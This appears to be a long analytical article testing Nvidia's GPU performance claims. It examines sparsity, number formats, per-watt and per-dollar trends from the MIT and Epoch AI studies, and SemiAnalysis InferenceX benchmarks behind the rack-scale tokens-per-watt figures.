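The review *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) likewise calls the potential of sparsity "largely untapped" in production systems. Large AI companies often write their own inference software and could be using sparsity without announcing it, so its removal from open-source tools doesn't show that nobody uses it. But if pruning reliably doubled speed without reducing quality, users of those tools would have had a strong reason to keep it.

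### Sparse figures in data sheets and keynotes

The table compares dense and sparse peak speeds, in quadrillions of operations per second, for each generation's shortest widely used number format. The A100's figures come from Mishra and colleagues, those for the next three chips from Wccftech, and Rubin's from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Format | Dense | Sparse | Gain from sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
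| A100 | INT8 | 0.624 | 1.248 | 2.0 |
| H100 | FP8 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Blackwell | NVFP4 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Blackwell Ultra | NVFP4 | 15 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Rubin | NVFP4 | 35 | 50 | 1.4 |

Nvidia used the dense figure when it presented Blackwell Ultra in March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* (2025) reported that the chip was 1.5 times as fast as the B200. It would have been no faster in sparse figures.

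Nvidia's specifications for a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs mix the two conventions. They list 4-bit speed as 1,440 quadrillion operations per second with sparsity and 1,080 without. For the other Tensor Core formats, they list only the speed with sparsity, as a footnote explains. Comparing the dense 4-bit figure with the 720 listed for FP8 would suggest that 4-bit arithmetic is 1.5 times as fast, but it is three times as fast when both figures exclude sparsity.

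With Rubin, Nvidia returned to a sparse headline figure, at least for inference. Nvidia's specifications list 50 quadrillion operations per second for inference, footnoted as sparse, and 35 for training, footnoted as dense. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* also labeled the 50 as sparse. Coverage of the January launch was less clear. SiliconANGLE (2026) compared Rubin's 50 with Blackwell's dense figure of 10, and Tom's Hardware reported inference performance "5x that of Blackwell GB200".

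### Nvidia's case for sparsity

According to Merritt, Dally says sparsity simplifies a model's weights without compromising accuracy. That claim is fair for the fully retrained networks of 2021, but not for most of the language models pruned since. In his 2022 slides, Dally proposed going further by applying sparsity to activations as well as weights and keeping only 25 or 10 percent of the values instead of 50. Keeping 25 percent would double peak throughput again if models remained accurate enough.

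According to the same slides, achieving a real energy saving from sparsity is "surprisingly difficult" because the overhead of handling irregular patterns easily outweighs the saved arithmetic. Two experimental chips that exploited irregular zeros achieved only marginal gains as whole systems. The fixed 2:4 pattern avoids much of this overhead but requires the model to fit the hardware.

Rubin is Nvidia's attempt to remove that burden. At the 2026 Hot Chips conference, the company presented "adaptive sparsity", which skips values close to zero. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Nvidia said the new pattern is more general than Blackwell's 4-bit one and that most models need no changes or retraining. Customers turn it on with a software setting. Nvidia also presented benchmark scores for a large Qwen3.5 model, which were close to the dense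 results.

Rubin also applies sparsity to attention, the part of a model that calculates how strongly each token should draw on every earlier one. Nvidia said that dropping the weakest connections makes some of the later steps about twice as fast. In Qin's tests on older GPUs, keeping the two highest of every four attention scores caused relatively little damage, and in some tests the model found information in long texts better than it did with rounding. Math scores never improved significantly. Selecting the scores took so long on those GPUs that 16-bit attention ran at about half its dense speed. Rubin has dedicated hardware for the selection, which could solve that problem.

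Rubin's accuracy results so far come from Nvidia, and the earlier record of pruning without retraining is a reason to want independent tests. Even if the feature works perfectly, it adds only 43 percent to Rubin's peak speed, whereas sparsity doubled the H100's.

### How sparse figures inflate comparisons

The best argument against using sparse figures is that older chips don't have them. Dally's chart compares the H100's sparse speed with the K20X's dense speed. With the H100's dense figure, the thousandfold gain falls to about 500-fold, and the doubling time rises from 12 months to a little over 13. Counting only the 1.42-fold speedup from sparsity that Qin measured on the H100's linear layers gives a gain of about 710-fold. Sparsity has a modest effect on a ten-year trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues avoid the problem by basing their main growth rates on dense operations.

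The distortion is much greater when comparing one generation with the next. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in dense figures and 2.5 times as fast in sparse ones. It is five times as fast only when Rubin's figure includes sparsity and Blackwell's does not. Over two years, a 5-fold gain means doubling every 10 months, a 3.5-fold gain every 13 months and a 2.5-fold gain every 18 months. Only the mixed comparison meets the strong version of Huang's law, which requires at least a 4-fold gain in two years.

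Nvidia could defend the mixed comparison on practical grounds. Blackwell's sparse 4-bit mode damages models so badly that few customers can use it, so the dense figure fairly measures what Blackwell offers them. If adaptive sparsity is as harmless as Nvidia says, Rubin's sparse figure is fair too. But part of the 5-fold gain would then come from making an old feature usable, and Nvidia can't count that improvement again in the next generation.

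## Chip progress with precision, power and price held fixed

Sparsity and narrower formats both raise a chip's peak speed without making the original calculation faster. Nvidia's steepest trend line for single chips includes both. At the Computex trade show in June 2024, Huang said that Nvidia's AI computing speed had risen a thousandfold in eight years. According to IoT World Today, he cited a rise from 19 trillion operations per second on 2016's Pascal GPUs to 20,000 trillion on Blackwell. That is a 1,053-fold increase, or a doubling about every ten months. Doubling every two years would have produced a 16-fold gain.

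### From 1,000-fold to 130-fold

*NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture, Powering the AI Factory* (Wright, 2024) reproduced the chart with the number format of each point. The table converts every value to dense 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second. The conversion divides by 2 where Nvidia counted sparsity, then by 2 for an 8-bit format or by 4 for a 4-bit one.

| Generation | Year on chart | Speed on chart | Format | Sparsity counted | Dense 16-bit speed | Gain over the generation before |
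|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 2016 | 19 | FP16 | no | 19 | |
| Volta | 2018 | 130 | FP16 | no | 130 | 6.8 |
| Ampere | 2020 | 620 | FP16 | yes | 310 | 2.4 |
| Hopper | 2022 | 4,000 | FP8 | yes | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 20,000 | FP4 | yes | 2,500 | 2.5 |

The converted speeds closely match the 16-bit figures that the research group Epoch AI lists for these chips. They leave a gain of

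1,053 / (2 × 4) = 132,

or a doubling every 14 months. This is about eight times the gain that Moore's law would have given.

The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) removed the factor of 4 for the narrower format but not the gain from sparsity, and got a 263-fold increase. It still described the result as impressive, because it estimated that the throughput of ordinary server processors grows only four- or fivefold in eight years.

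The figure of 132 depends slightly on which versions of the chips one compares. Epoch AI lists 2,500 trillion operations per second for the Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems but about 2,200 for the B200 on its own. Using the B200 figure lowers the gain to just under 120-fold. The chart's 19 for Pascal is also for a slower version of the P100, and the faster version reaches 21, the value Dally used.

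### Per die, per watt and per dollar

Blackwell's 2.5-fold gain over the previous generation came mainly from adding a second die. The eight-year gain per die is 66-fold, and even that comparison favors Blackwell because each of its dies is about a third larger than the P100's.

The faster P100 uses 300 watts, so it performs about 0.07 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. The highest value among the top GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied is 2.25 trillion, which matches a B200 performing 2,250 trillion operations per second on 1,000 watts. That is a 32-fold gain per watt, twice what Moore's law would have given. But four generations of Dennard scaling, at up to 2.8-fold each, would have given about 60-fold.

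Prices rose even faster than power. The Next Platform put the launch price of a P100 at about $5,000 and expected a Blackwell GPU to cost $35,000 to $40,000, roughly 7.5 times as much. Dividing the 132-fold gain by 7.5 leaves about 18-fold per dollar, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. A later Nvidia chart, which the investment firm BOND reprinted, implies a somewhat larger gain. The chart appears to hold the budget fixed, since the number of GPUs falls from 46,000 to 11,000. Their combined speed rises 225-fold, and removing the same factor of 8 for sparsity and format leaves a 28-fold gain.

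| Comparison, 2016 to 2024 | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chart | 1,053 | 10 months |
| Dense arithmetic, mixed formats | 526 | 11 months |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic | 132 | 14 months |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic per die | 66 | 16 months |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic per watt | 32 | 19 months |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic per dollar | 18 to 28 | 20 to 23 months |
| Doubling every two years | 16 | 24 months |

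Customers whose models work well in FP4 still benefit from the fourfold speedup from narrower formats, but speed gains at fixed precision are a better guide to how much progress can continue.

### A favorable starting point

The P100 was Nvidia's last flagship data-center GPU without Tensor Cores, so a chart that begins with it includes the whole one-time gain from matrix instructions. A chart that begins one generation later shows a much smaller gain. From the V100 of 2017 to the B200 of 2024, dense 16-bit speed rose 18-fold, compared with 11-fold for the Moore's law rate of doubling every two years. The gain was 9-fold per die and only 5.4-fold per watt, because power rose from 300 watts to 1,000. By those two measures, Nvidia's 16-bit arithmetic has improved more slowly than Moore's law since Tensor Cores arrived.

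AMD's record supports the idea that much of the early gain came from a single step, the addition of matrix circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in FP16 in 2017, when only Nvidia had these circuits. AMD added its own in 2020, and by 2025 its best GPU was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. Those ratios imply that AMD's 16-bit speed rose about 100-fold in eight years, close to the 132-fold gain from Nvidia's P100 to Blackwell. Both gains are measured from a chip without matrix circuits to one with them.

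### The MIT study of 102 GPUs

Results that depend this much on the end points call for a method that uses the chips in between. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each quantity:

*Y* = *α* × *e*^(*βt*),

where *t* is the year. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope *β*. The annual growth rate is then *e*^*β* − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / *β*. The team did this for all the GPUs and again for the fastest GPU of each year. The table shows the results without sparsity. The per-watt rate for all GPUs and the per-dollar rate for the fastest ones follow from the study's other growth rates.

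| Quantity | All GPUs, growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Fastest GPUs, growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 1.43 | 69% | 1.32 |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 1.67 | 58% | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 | 30% | 2.7 |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 | 23% | 3.4 |
| Power | 5% | 15 | 9% | 8.5 |
| FP16 speed per watt | 55% | 1.6 | 55% | 1.6 |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 | 38% | 2.2 |

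Counting sparsity shortens the doubling time for FP16 speed to 1.27 years, or growth of 73 percent a year, the fastest rate in the study for all GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues contrast this with the 138 percent a year implied by the Computex version of Huang's law. They object that the chart mixes formats and rests on only five chips.

Their own FP16 series also partly mixes precisions. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the team used FP32 speeds for earlier chips, which means the series counts the move from 32 bits to 16 as progress. Spread over 18 years, one extra doubling adds about six percentage points to annual growth, and the effect on a fitted line is somewhat larger because the doubling falls near the middle of the period. The team argues that FP32 speed is what users would have had, because older chips could handle 16-bit numbers only through software emulation.

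The FP32 series has a similar weakness. From 2020 on, it uses Tensor Core speeds in TF32, which Epoch AI labels a 19-bit format. So neither series holds precision completely fixed, and both are probably slightly too high.

The price and power trends are less certain than the speed trends. The team found launch prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs, partly because large customers negotiate their own deals. Power rose slowly across the full set of GPUs, largely because a standard expansion card can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the GPUs are rated between 200 and 300. But the power of the fastest GPUs, which customers use for the largest AI models, rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025.

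The study also compares GPUs with older processors, which makes their progress look less impressive than the comparison with transistor counts does. At fixed precision, the fastest GPUs improved by 69 percent a year, slightly below the rate that an earlier study found for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Moore's law and Dennard scaling both held.

### Total Processing Performance

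Measuring progress in one number format over two decades has a drawback, because chip designers may stop devoting much silicon to that format. Total Processing Performance (TPP) does not require choosing one. It is a chip's peak dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format, using whichever supported format gives the highest result. An FP8 speed of 2,000 and an FP16 speed of 1,000 both give a TPP of 16,000, so halving the bits does not raise TPP if speed only doubles.

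The US Commerce Department devised total processing performance (TPP) for its export controls. The 2022 rules set a limit of 4,800 for chips that also had fast connections to other chips. The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992 (624 × 8), just above the limit.

For most of Nvidia's GPUs, TPP is nearly the same in every Tensor Core format below 32 bits, but this is not true of the latest generations, as the next table shows. The Blackwell figures are for the GPUs in GB200 and GB300 systems.

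| GPU | TPP in FP16 | TPP in FP8 | TPP in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16,000 | 16,000 | not supported |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in 8-bit arithmetic but only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which is less than Moore's law would give in two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues left FP8 and FP4 out of their study, reasoning that speeds in those formats normally follow FP16. That was reasonable for most of their chips, but the same approach would miss most of Rubin's progress.

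The 3.5-fold gain is good evidence for Nvidia's claim because it compares the same format in both generations without sparsity, and 8-bit formats reduce most models' accuracy very little. From the H100 to Rubin, dense FP8 speed rose almost ninefold in four years, doubling every 15 months. Some of this increase came from shifting silicon away from older formats. Rubin's INT8 speed is far below the H100's, and Nvidia can't keep making gains this way once those formats have little silicon left.

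TPP reduces the effect of changing number formats but does not eliminate it, because a chip can still score higher if its designer favors narrower numbers. Blackwell Ultra's higher score comes entirely from its 4-bit circuits, which are three times as fast as its 8-bit ones.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI tracks a wider range of chips than the MIT team, with a database of more than 180 AI accelerators that includes chips from AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. In that database, 16-bit speed grows by 36 percent a year and doubles every 2.3 years, slower than Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts the improvement at roughly 40 percent a year.

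Its newest work concerns price. Epoch AI estimated how much performance buyers got for the money they spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The calculation for a quarter is

performance per dollar = total TPP of all chips sold / total spending on them.

A chip that accounts for half the spending has half the influence on the result. Across 24 types of chip, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which includes the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

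Growth in performance per dollar was very uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024 it was only 6 percent a year, because most of the money went to the H100 and the closely related H200. It then rose to roughly 100 percent a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Buyers got 23 percent more performance per dollar in 2024 than in 2023, and 91 percent more in 2025 than in 2024. A three-year average that contains one such switch is a weak basis for a forecast. Using only the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year instead of 49.

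US export rules also affect the average. Under these rules, Nvidia sold China the H20, which offered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. The H20 accounted for more than a tenth of all spending in early 2025 and almost none by the end of that year, so the average rose without any improvement in technology.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard it updated on November 5, 2026, still lists the 49 percent rate. The underlying sales data end in 2025, so the estimate does not yet reflect the performance per dollar of Rubin, the newest generation.

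Over a longer period, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the TPP of the P100 and costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after inflation. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, whereas doubling every two years would give a 23-fold gain over the same nine years. But the 200-fold figure uses the GB300's 4-bit speed. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the gain is 132-fold, or 24-fold per dollar, which is about the pace of Moore's law.

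In an often-cited 2022 study, Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, including many for video games, and found that FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. Epoch compared this with Huang's original figure of a 25-fold gain in five years, a doubling every 1.1 years, and judged the law a poor fit. It also considered any doubling time below two years implausible for GPU price-performance. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it measured only FP32 and FP16 speeds and its data end before the H100 and Blackwell.

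### Why the two groups disagree

The widest gap is in 16-bit speed, where Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT find growth of 62 percent a year and Epoch AI finds 36 percent. Most of the gap probably comes from how each group treats Tensor Cores. The MIT team uses the Tensor Core speed as soon as a GPU has one, so its trend includes the 2017 jump. Epoch AI tracks Tensor Core speeds separately. For instance, it lists the H100 at 130 trillion operations per second in the ordinary FP16 series and 990 trillion in the Tensor Core series.

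The MIT team argues for a single series because ordinary circuits and Tensor Cores share limited space on the chip. Nvidia removed ordinary circuits from the B300 to make room for more Tensor Cores, and a series that tracks only ordinary circuits would show this as a decline. This is a good argument when the aim is to describe what AI users gained. But a chip can switch to matrix circuits only once, so Epoch AI's approach is better for estimating the pace of progress after the switch. Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated that the speedups from lower-precision formats and Tensor Cores were equivalent to three to nine years of ordinary progress.

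Epoch AI does not fully separate ordinary FP16 speeds from Tensor Core speeds, however. Its ordinary FP16 series lists the B200 at 2,200 trillion operations per second, the same as the chip's Tensor Core speed. The 36 percent figure would presumably be lower without such entries.

The choice of chips also affects the estimates. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Epoch AI gives a rarely used chip as much weight as a popular one. Their own study has the same limitation within Nvidia's range, where a minor variant of the V100 counts as much as the H100. Only Epoch AI's price-performance estimate weights chips by their sales, but it mixes market prices with production costs. Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's profit margin, while Google and Amazon get their own chips at close to cost. Google's TPU v6e thus appears 2.5 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's GB300.

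Epoch AI and the MIT team report similar growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI's rate is 49 percent a year adjusted for inflation and 45 percent unadjusted. The MIT team, which does not adjust for inflation, reports 41 percent for FP16, or 50 percent with sparsity. The two results cover very different periods, so their agreement may be partly luck, but neither suggests that buyers get twice as much arithmetic for their money each year.

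A study by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, which included laptop and gaming GPUs and ignored Tensor Cores, found that speed grew by only 23 percent a year. Published estimates of annual growth in GPU speed range from that figure to the Computex chart's 138 percent.

### What peak figures leave out

All of these estimates use peak speeds from data sheets. Nvidia calculates these speeds at a boost clock, which a GPU can sustain only briefly before it exceeds its power rating. Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated that AI training typically achieves 20 to 70 percent of peak speed. The growth rates would still be right if that share had stayed constant, but it may not have, because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed.

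The P100 could read 732 gigabytes per second from its external memory, and Blackwell can read 8,000. This 11-fold gain in eight years falls short of the 16-fold gain that doubling every two years would give. Memory speed often limits how fast a language model can answer a single user, so 11-fold may be a better figure for that work than 132-fold. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 lets the chip read four times as many weights per second, which raises the gain to 44-fold.

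A chart of peak speeds can also understate progress. A second claim on the slide that Wright reproduced is that the energy needed to produce one token fell 45,000-fold between Pascal and Blackwell, from 17,000 joules to 0.4. The rise in peak speed per watt, including gains from sparsity and narrower formats, explains only about 300-fold of this. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. Stored as 16-bit numbers, these take up 3.6 terabytes, so holding them would require at least 225 P100s with 16 gigabytes of memory each. The claim describes a real advantage of newer systems, but it compares them on a task for which nobody would have used a P100.

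Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch introduced in November 2026 to try to measure such advantages more systematically. The index accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, but the difference between them suggests that recent hardware has improved more at inference than in arithmetic speed.

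### Which versions of the claim survive

The peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs has grown faster than Moore's law over the past two decades. The MIT team's doubling time of 1.43 years is well under the two years of Moore's law, and correcting for the early FP32 values would not change that. Part of the lead came from Tensor Cores and part from using larger dies and more of them. Since 2022, 8-bit speed has outpaced Moore's law by a wider margin, mainly because of Rubin.

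The strong version of Huang's law, in which performance at least doubles every year, does not hold for dense 16-bit speed, which took 14 months to double even from the P100, the most favorable starting point. Performance doubles yearly only if the calculation includes gains from narrower formats, sparsity or both.

The evidence on energy efficiency is mixed. The MIT team's estimate is faster than a doubling every two years, Epoch AI's is about equal to that pace, and flagship GPUs since the V100 have improved more slowly. Long-run evidence suggests that performance per dollar has improved at close to the pace of Moore's law. Epoch AI's recent estimate is slightly faster, but too uncertain to rule out an equal pace. Performance per dollar is the most relevant measure for Moore's original observation, which included a condition on cost. Nvidia's chips have become much faster but also much more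 expensive, so the performance buyers get per dollar has grown at about the rate Moore described in 1975.

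## Rack-scale claims of 35 to 50 times more output per watt

Nvidia's best GPU in 2024 could do about 32 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as its best GPU in 2016. In his March 2026 keynote, Huang claimed a 35- to 50-fold gain in tokens per watt from a single generation, from Hopper to Grace Blackwell NVL72. The NVL72 is a rack in which 72 Blackwell GPUs share fast links. Huang estimated that Moore's law would have given a 1.5-fold gain.

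Arithmetic speed improved far less than that between the two generations. The new figures measure how many tokens a whole system delivers when every user must receive them at a certain speed, and the multiple depends heavily on the speed chosen.

### Where 35 and 50 come from

Huang told the audience that he had promised a 35-fold gain a year earlier and that nobody had believed him. *NVIDIA at GTC 2025* (2025), a summary of the earlier keynote, lists a 25-fold gain at equal power and a 40-fold gain with Dynamo, Nvidia's software for spreading inference over many GPUs. Huang credited the 50-fold figure to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, and said Patel had accused him of "sandbagging".

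Nvidia had already published both numbers in February, in a blog post by Eassa, *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*. The 50 is the gain in tokens per megawatt, and the 35 is the reduction in cost per token. Both are "up to" figures for services that answer very quickly, and both apply to the GB300, the later Blackwell Ultra version of the rack, not the original GB200. Huang mentioned none of these details when he quoted the 50. Nvidia's *2026 Highlights* (2026) attributes the nearly 50-fold gain to "real-world workloads", although the SemiAnalysis tests behind it used random text of fixed length.

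### Checking the 350-fold claim

Huang also claimed that the output of a one-gigawatt data center would rise 350-fold in two years. Nvidia's transcript runs the end point and the multiple together as "700,000,350 times". SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying "from 2 million per second to 700 million", which is a 350-fold rise. ChainCatcher also reports a 350-fold rise but gives the starting figure as 22 million, and a rise from 22 million to 700 million is only 32-fold. The correct starting figure is therefore almost certainly 2 million.

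Huang did not name the model or the speed per user. Earlier in the keynote, he said that Blackwell produced 35 times as much as Hopper in the class of service that earns providers the most, and that Rubin produced ten times as much as Blackwell in the most expensive class. Multiplying these gains gives 350. If Nvidia got its number this way, it may combine gains at two different speeds.

The starting figure is also suspiciously low. Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, read Nvidia's 2025 chart as showing that one megawatt of Hopper GPUs produces 2 million tokens per second. A gigawatt would then produce 2 billion, nearly three times what Huang promised for Rubin in 2026. For both charts to be right, the 2026 chart must assume a much larger model, a much higher speed per user, or both.

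Huang's revenue example gives a far smaller gain. He divided a gigawatt of power equally among four classes of service, from free to premium. With this mix, Blackwell generated five times as much revenue as Hopper, and Rubin five times as much as Blackwell. That is a 25-fold gain over two generations, even though the example gives extra weight to the fast, expensive tokens on which the new systems do best.

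### Total output against speed per user

A GPU writes answers in steps, and each step normally adds one token to every answer in progress. At each step it must read the model's weights from memory, which takes the same time for one user as for a hundred. Serving more users at once therefore raises total output, but it makes each step longer, so every user waits longer for the next token. Engineers call each user's token speed "interactivity." In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) compare choosing between total output and interactivity to choosing between a city bus and a race car.

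A simplified model shows what this does to comparisons. Suppose that a step takes a fixed time *a*, plus a time *b* for each of *n* users:

step time = *a* + *bn*.

Each user receives *s* = 1 / (*a* + *bn*) tokens per second, and the system as a whole produces *n* × *s*. Solving the first equation for *n* and substituting gives

total output = (1 − *as*) / *b*.

Output falls linearly as speed per user rises, and reaches zero at a speed of 1/*a*. In a hypothetical example, the older system has *a* = 10 milliseconds and *b* = 0.1 milliseconds, and the newer one has *a* = 4 milliseconds and *b* = 0.025 milliseconds.

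| Tokens per second per user | Users on older system | Total output, older | Total output, newer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 36,800 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 32,000 | 6.4 |
| 80 | 25 | 2,000 | 27,200 | 13.6 |
| 95 | about 5 | 500 | 24,800 | 50 |
| 99 | about 1 | 100 | 24,160 | 242 |
| 120 | none | impossible | 20,800 | undefined |

The newer system's fixed time is 2.5 times shorter and its time per user is four times shorter, so no part of it is 50 times better. The ratio gets so large because the older system is close to its speed limit of 100 tokens per second and has almost no capacity left for additional users.

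At a fixed total output of 500 tokens per second, the older system gives each user 95 tokens per second and the newer one gives 247. The newer system is therefore only 2.6 times as fast per user at the operating point where the table shows a 50-fold gain.

The 50-fold advantage is still real for a company that has promised its customers 95 tokens per second, because it would need 50 of the older systems to replace one new system. A company whose customers are content with 20 tokens per second would need fewer than five.

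Real curves bend because engineers divide a model among GPUs differently at different target speeds, but the trade-off is just as steep. Patel and colleagues estimate that on Nvidia's B200, a million output tokens cost $0.56 at 50 tokens per second per user and about $4 at 125, which is seven times the cost for 2.5 times the speed. They note that Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 similarly offered about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price.

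### What InferenceX measured

InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, is an open-source benchmark from SemiAnalysis that traces the whole curve for each system. The February 2026 edition ran on nearly 1,000 GPUs, including six Nvidia models from the past four years. Nvidia and AMD lend the machines and their engineers help tune them, so the results show what each product can do when experts configure it.

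The main test model is DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The H100, from the Hopper generation, ran it in FP8, and the Blackwell racks ran it in both FP8 and FP4. The H100 also ran modern serving software, so the comparison did not rely on a poorly optimized baseline.

| Tokens per second per user | Systems compared | Measure | Ratio |
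|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Blackwell racks and H100 | tokens per dollar | 9.7 |
| 75 | GB200 rack and H100 | tokens per GPU | up to 55 |
| 116 | GB200 rack in FP4 and H100 in FP8 | tokens per GPU | 98 |
| 116 | GB300 rack in FP4 and H100 in FP8 | tokens per GPU | 100 |
| 116 | Blackwell racks and H100 | tokens per dollar | 65 |

The figures per GPU are higher than Nvidia's 50-fold gain per megawatt because each Blackwell GPU uses more power. By these figures, a 50-fold gain per watt is achievable, but the gain is far smaller at ordinary speeds. Patel and colleagues found that a typical company selling access to DeepSeek R1 delivered about 35 tokens per second to each user. Near that speed, Blackwell's advantage per dollar was about tenfold.

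At the other end, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes 150 tokens per second as about 50 percent faster than the fast modes of leading models, which implies that those modes run at about 100. The ratio peaked at 116 tokens per second, which is therefore slightly faster than a premium service that costs customers several times the normal price.

In 2024 SemiAnalysis criticized Nvidia's claim of a 30-fold gain for Blackwell because Nvidia had compared an older GPU's worst case with a reasonable case for the new rack. Two years later, the firm wrote that Huang had promised too little. Its measurements support that conclusion for the maximum gain, but the earlier objection still applies because the largest ratios come from speeds at which the H100 can barely run the model.

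### What 72 linked GPUs add

DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token. Engineers can place different experts on different GPUs and send each token to the GPUs that hold the experts selected for it.

Spreading the experts across many GPUs greatly reduces memory traffic. If 32 GPUs share one copy of the model, each reads only about 21 billion weights per step. With five separate groups of eight GPUs, each group needs its own copy, and together the groups read 3.35 trillion weights. Wide sharing also leaves more memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each user's conversation, so the system can serve more users at once.

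The drawback is that every GPU must constantly exchange data with all the others. Nvidia's NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes per second from each GPU, while the ordinary network between servers carries 50 to 100. An H100 server links only eight GPUs by NVLink, but a Blackwell rack links 72.

Comparing the B200 with the GB200 rack isolates this effect because both use the same Blackwell dies, but B200 servers link only eight GPUs. In February 2026, each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 at 60 tokens per second per user, but had almost no advantage at 130. At the higher speed, each system serves so few users at once that their data doesn't fill even the slower network. Three months later, SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reported up to a 4.4-fold advantage at 125 tokens per second, with both systems using FP4 and a newer technique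 for predicting several tokens at once. The benefit of the links therefore depends on the software as well as the speed per user.

### What FP4 and faster memory add

Compared with FP8, FP4 nearly halves the data that a GPU must read for each weight and doubles Blackwell's peak arithmetic speed, but its effect in InferenceX was smaller. The GB300's maximum lead over the H100 was 100-fold in FP4 and 65-fold when both systems used FP8, so FP4 contributed a factor of about 1.5 to the 100-fold lead.

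Memory bandwidth rose from 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100 to 8 on Blackwell, a factor of 2.4. NVFP4 also stores each weight in 4.5 bits instead of 8, so one Blackwell GPU can read about 4.2 times as many weights per second as an H100. That is less than a tenth of a 50-fold improvement, but near the H100's limit, the shape of the curve turns moderate gains like this into huge ratios.

The amount of memory also affects output. According to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the GB300 produced up to 2.83 times as many tokens as the GB200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The two racks have the same memory bandwidth, and the GB300's 4-bit arithmetic is only 1.5 times as fast. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from the GB300's larger memory, which has more room for users' conversations after the model's weights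 are loaded.

Over the long run, bandwidth has lagged behind arithmetic. At the rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the fastest GPUs, 30 and 69 percent a year, the amount of arithmetic available per byte of memory traffic grows by

1.69 / 1.30 − 1 = 30 percent a year,

which means doubling every 2.6 years and rising about 14-fold in a decade. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, each new GPU must do more work with every weight it reads, and the easiest way is to serve more users per step. That pushes the system toward the slow end of the curve. Linking GPUs is a way around the problem, because it lets them combine their bandwidth to read a single copy of the model.

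Rubin departs from the trend. Its memory is 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell's after two years, a rise of 67 percent a year. One generation is weak evidence of the long-run rate, but the faster memory helps explain why Rubin does so well at high speeds.

### What serving software adds

A model answers a prompt in two phases that suit different settings. Reading the prompt, called prefill, mostly requires arithmetic, while writing the answer, called decoding, mostly requires memory bandwidth. When the same GPUs do both, new prompts keep interrupting answers in progress. Disaggregated serving gives each phase its own GPUs, but it then has to move the stored results of prefill to the GPUs that do the decoding. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, DeepSeek R1 produces about 500 megabytes of these results.

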